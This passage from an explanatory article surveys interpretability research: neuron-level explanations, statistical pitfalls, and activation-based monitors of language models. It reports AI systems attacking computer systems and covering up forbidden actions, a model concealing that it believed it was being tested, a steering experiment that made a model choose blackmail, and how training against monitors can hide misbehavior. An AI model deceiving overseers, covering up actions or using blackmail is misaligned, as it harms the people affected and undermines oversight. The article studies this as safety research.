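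Anthropic's team had focused on a complete account of how models work, which proved difficult. Over the past year, it has moved toward safety research that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also says the team increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

These changes fit the critics' prediction that full explanations would disappoint, but they do not confirm the argument about rare cases. Cost, slow progress and more urgent work would have been reasons to change direction even if short explanations could cover those cases. Both teams still study the insides of models. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that demanding results within ten years discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries.

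### A more optimistic view of neurons

Other researchers have become more hopeful about detailed mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of these units have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. The other 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, although the figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

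If this holds up, researchers could study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. It would help less with rare cases. Suppose that researchers understand 97 percent of neurons and that a behavior depends on 50 of them. If the gaps are independent, the chance that they understand all 50 is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

A neuron can also have a function that it rarely performs. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes a neuron that normally responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite an older study of BERT in which the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers used a different set of texts.

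A readable description may even be an illusion. Amodei compared his scan to an MRI, and MRIs can produce false findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions, because they had run so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

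### Watching a model while it runs

A monitor has an easier task than a forecaster because nobody has to think of the request in advance. The monitor reads a model's activations while the model handles a request, and can raise an alarm or stop the response. It needs only some internal sign that appears when the model is about to misbehave.

Tools that turn activations into text have made this more practical. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Accurate reconstruction suggests the words carry much of the activation's information, although the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

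Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and confirmed these findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The evidence for forecasting is weaker. Karvonen and colleagues gave a forecaster the same type of tool, but the tool did not help it predict which prompt edits would change a model's behavior. Goel and colleagues had more success at predicting the effects of interventions. They found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, but only one was connected to later features about acting on that desperation. Strengthening that feature made the model choose blackmail in a test where it normally refuses, while strengthening the others did not. This result identifies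 a feature worth watching, but it does not measure how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such text descriptions in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. They fall well short of the reliable detection Amodei hoped for by 2027.

False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and ten of them lead to harmful behavior. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch nine real cases. A second check with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about ten and still catch eight of the ten real cases, if the two checks make independent mistakes.

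Missed cases are harder to measure. If a monitor catches all 30 known examples of some misbehavior, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent by the 3/N rule, and it may miss more if new cases look different. Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labeled examples usually detected harmful text better than individual neurons, which need no labeled examples. But developers may not have enough examples of the rarest dangers to train a good classifier.

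Developers also can't use a monitor to learn before release how often a model will misbehave, so they still need a forecast to decide whether to release it. And if they train a model until the monitor's alarms stop, they may have removed the misbehavior, or only the internal sign of it. Amodei therefore advises against training production models directly on what interpretability tools find, and against using the same check too many times to guide changes during one training run.
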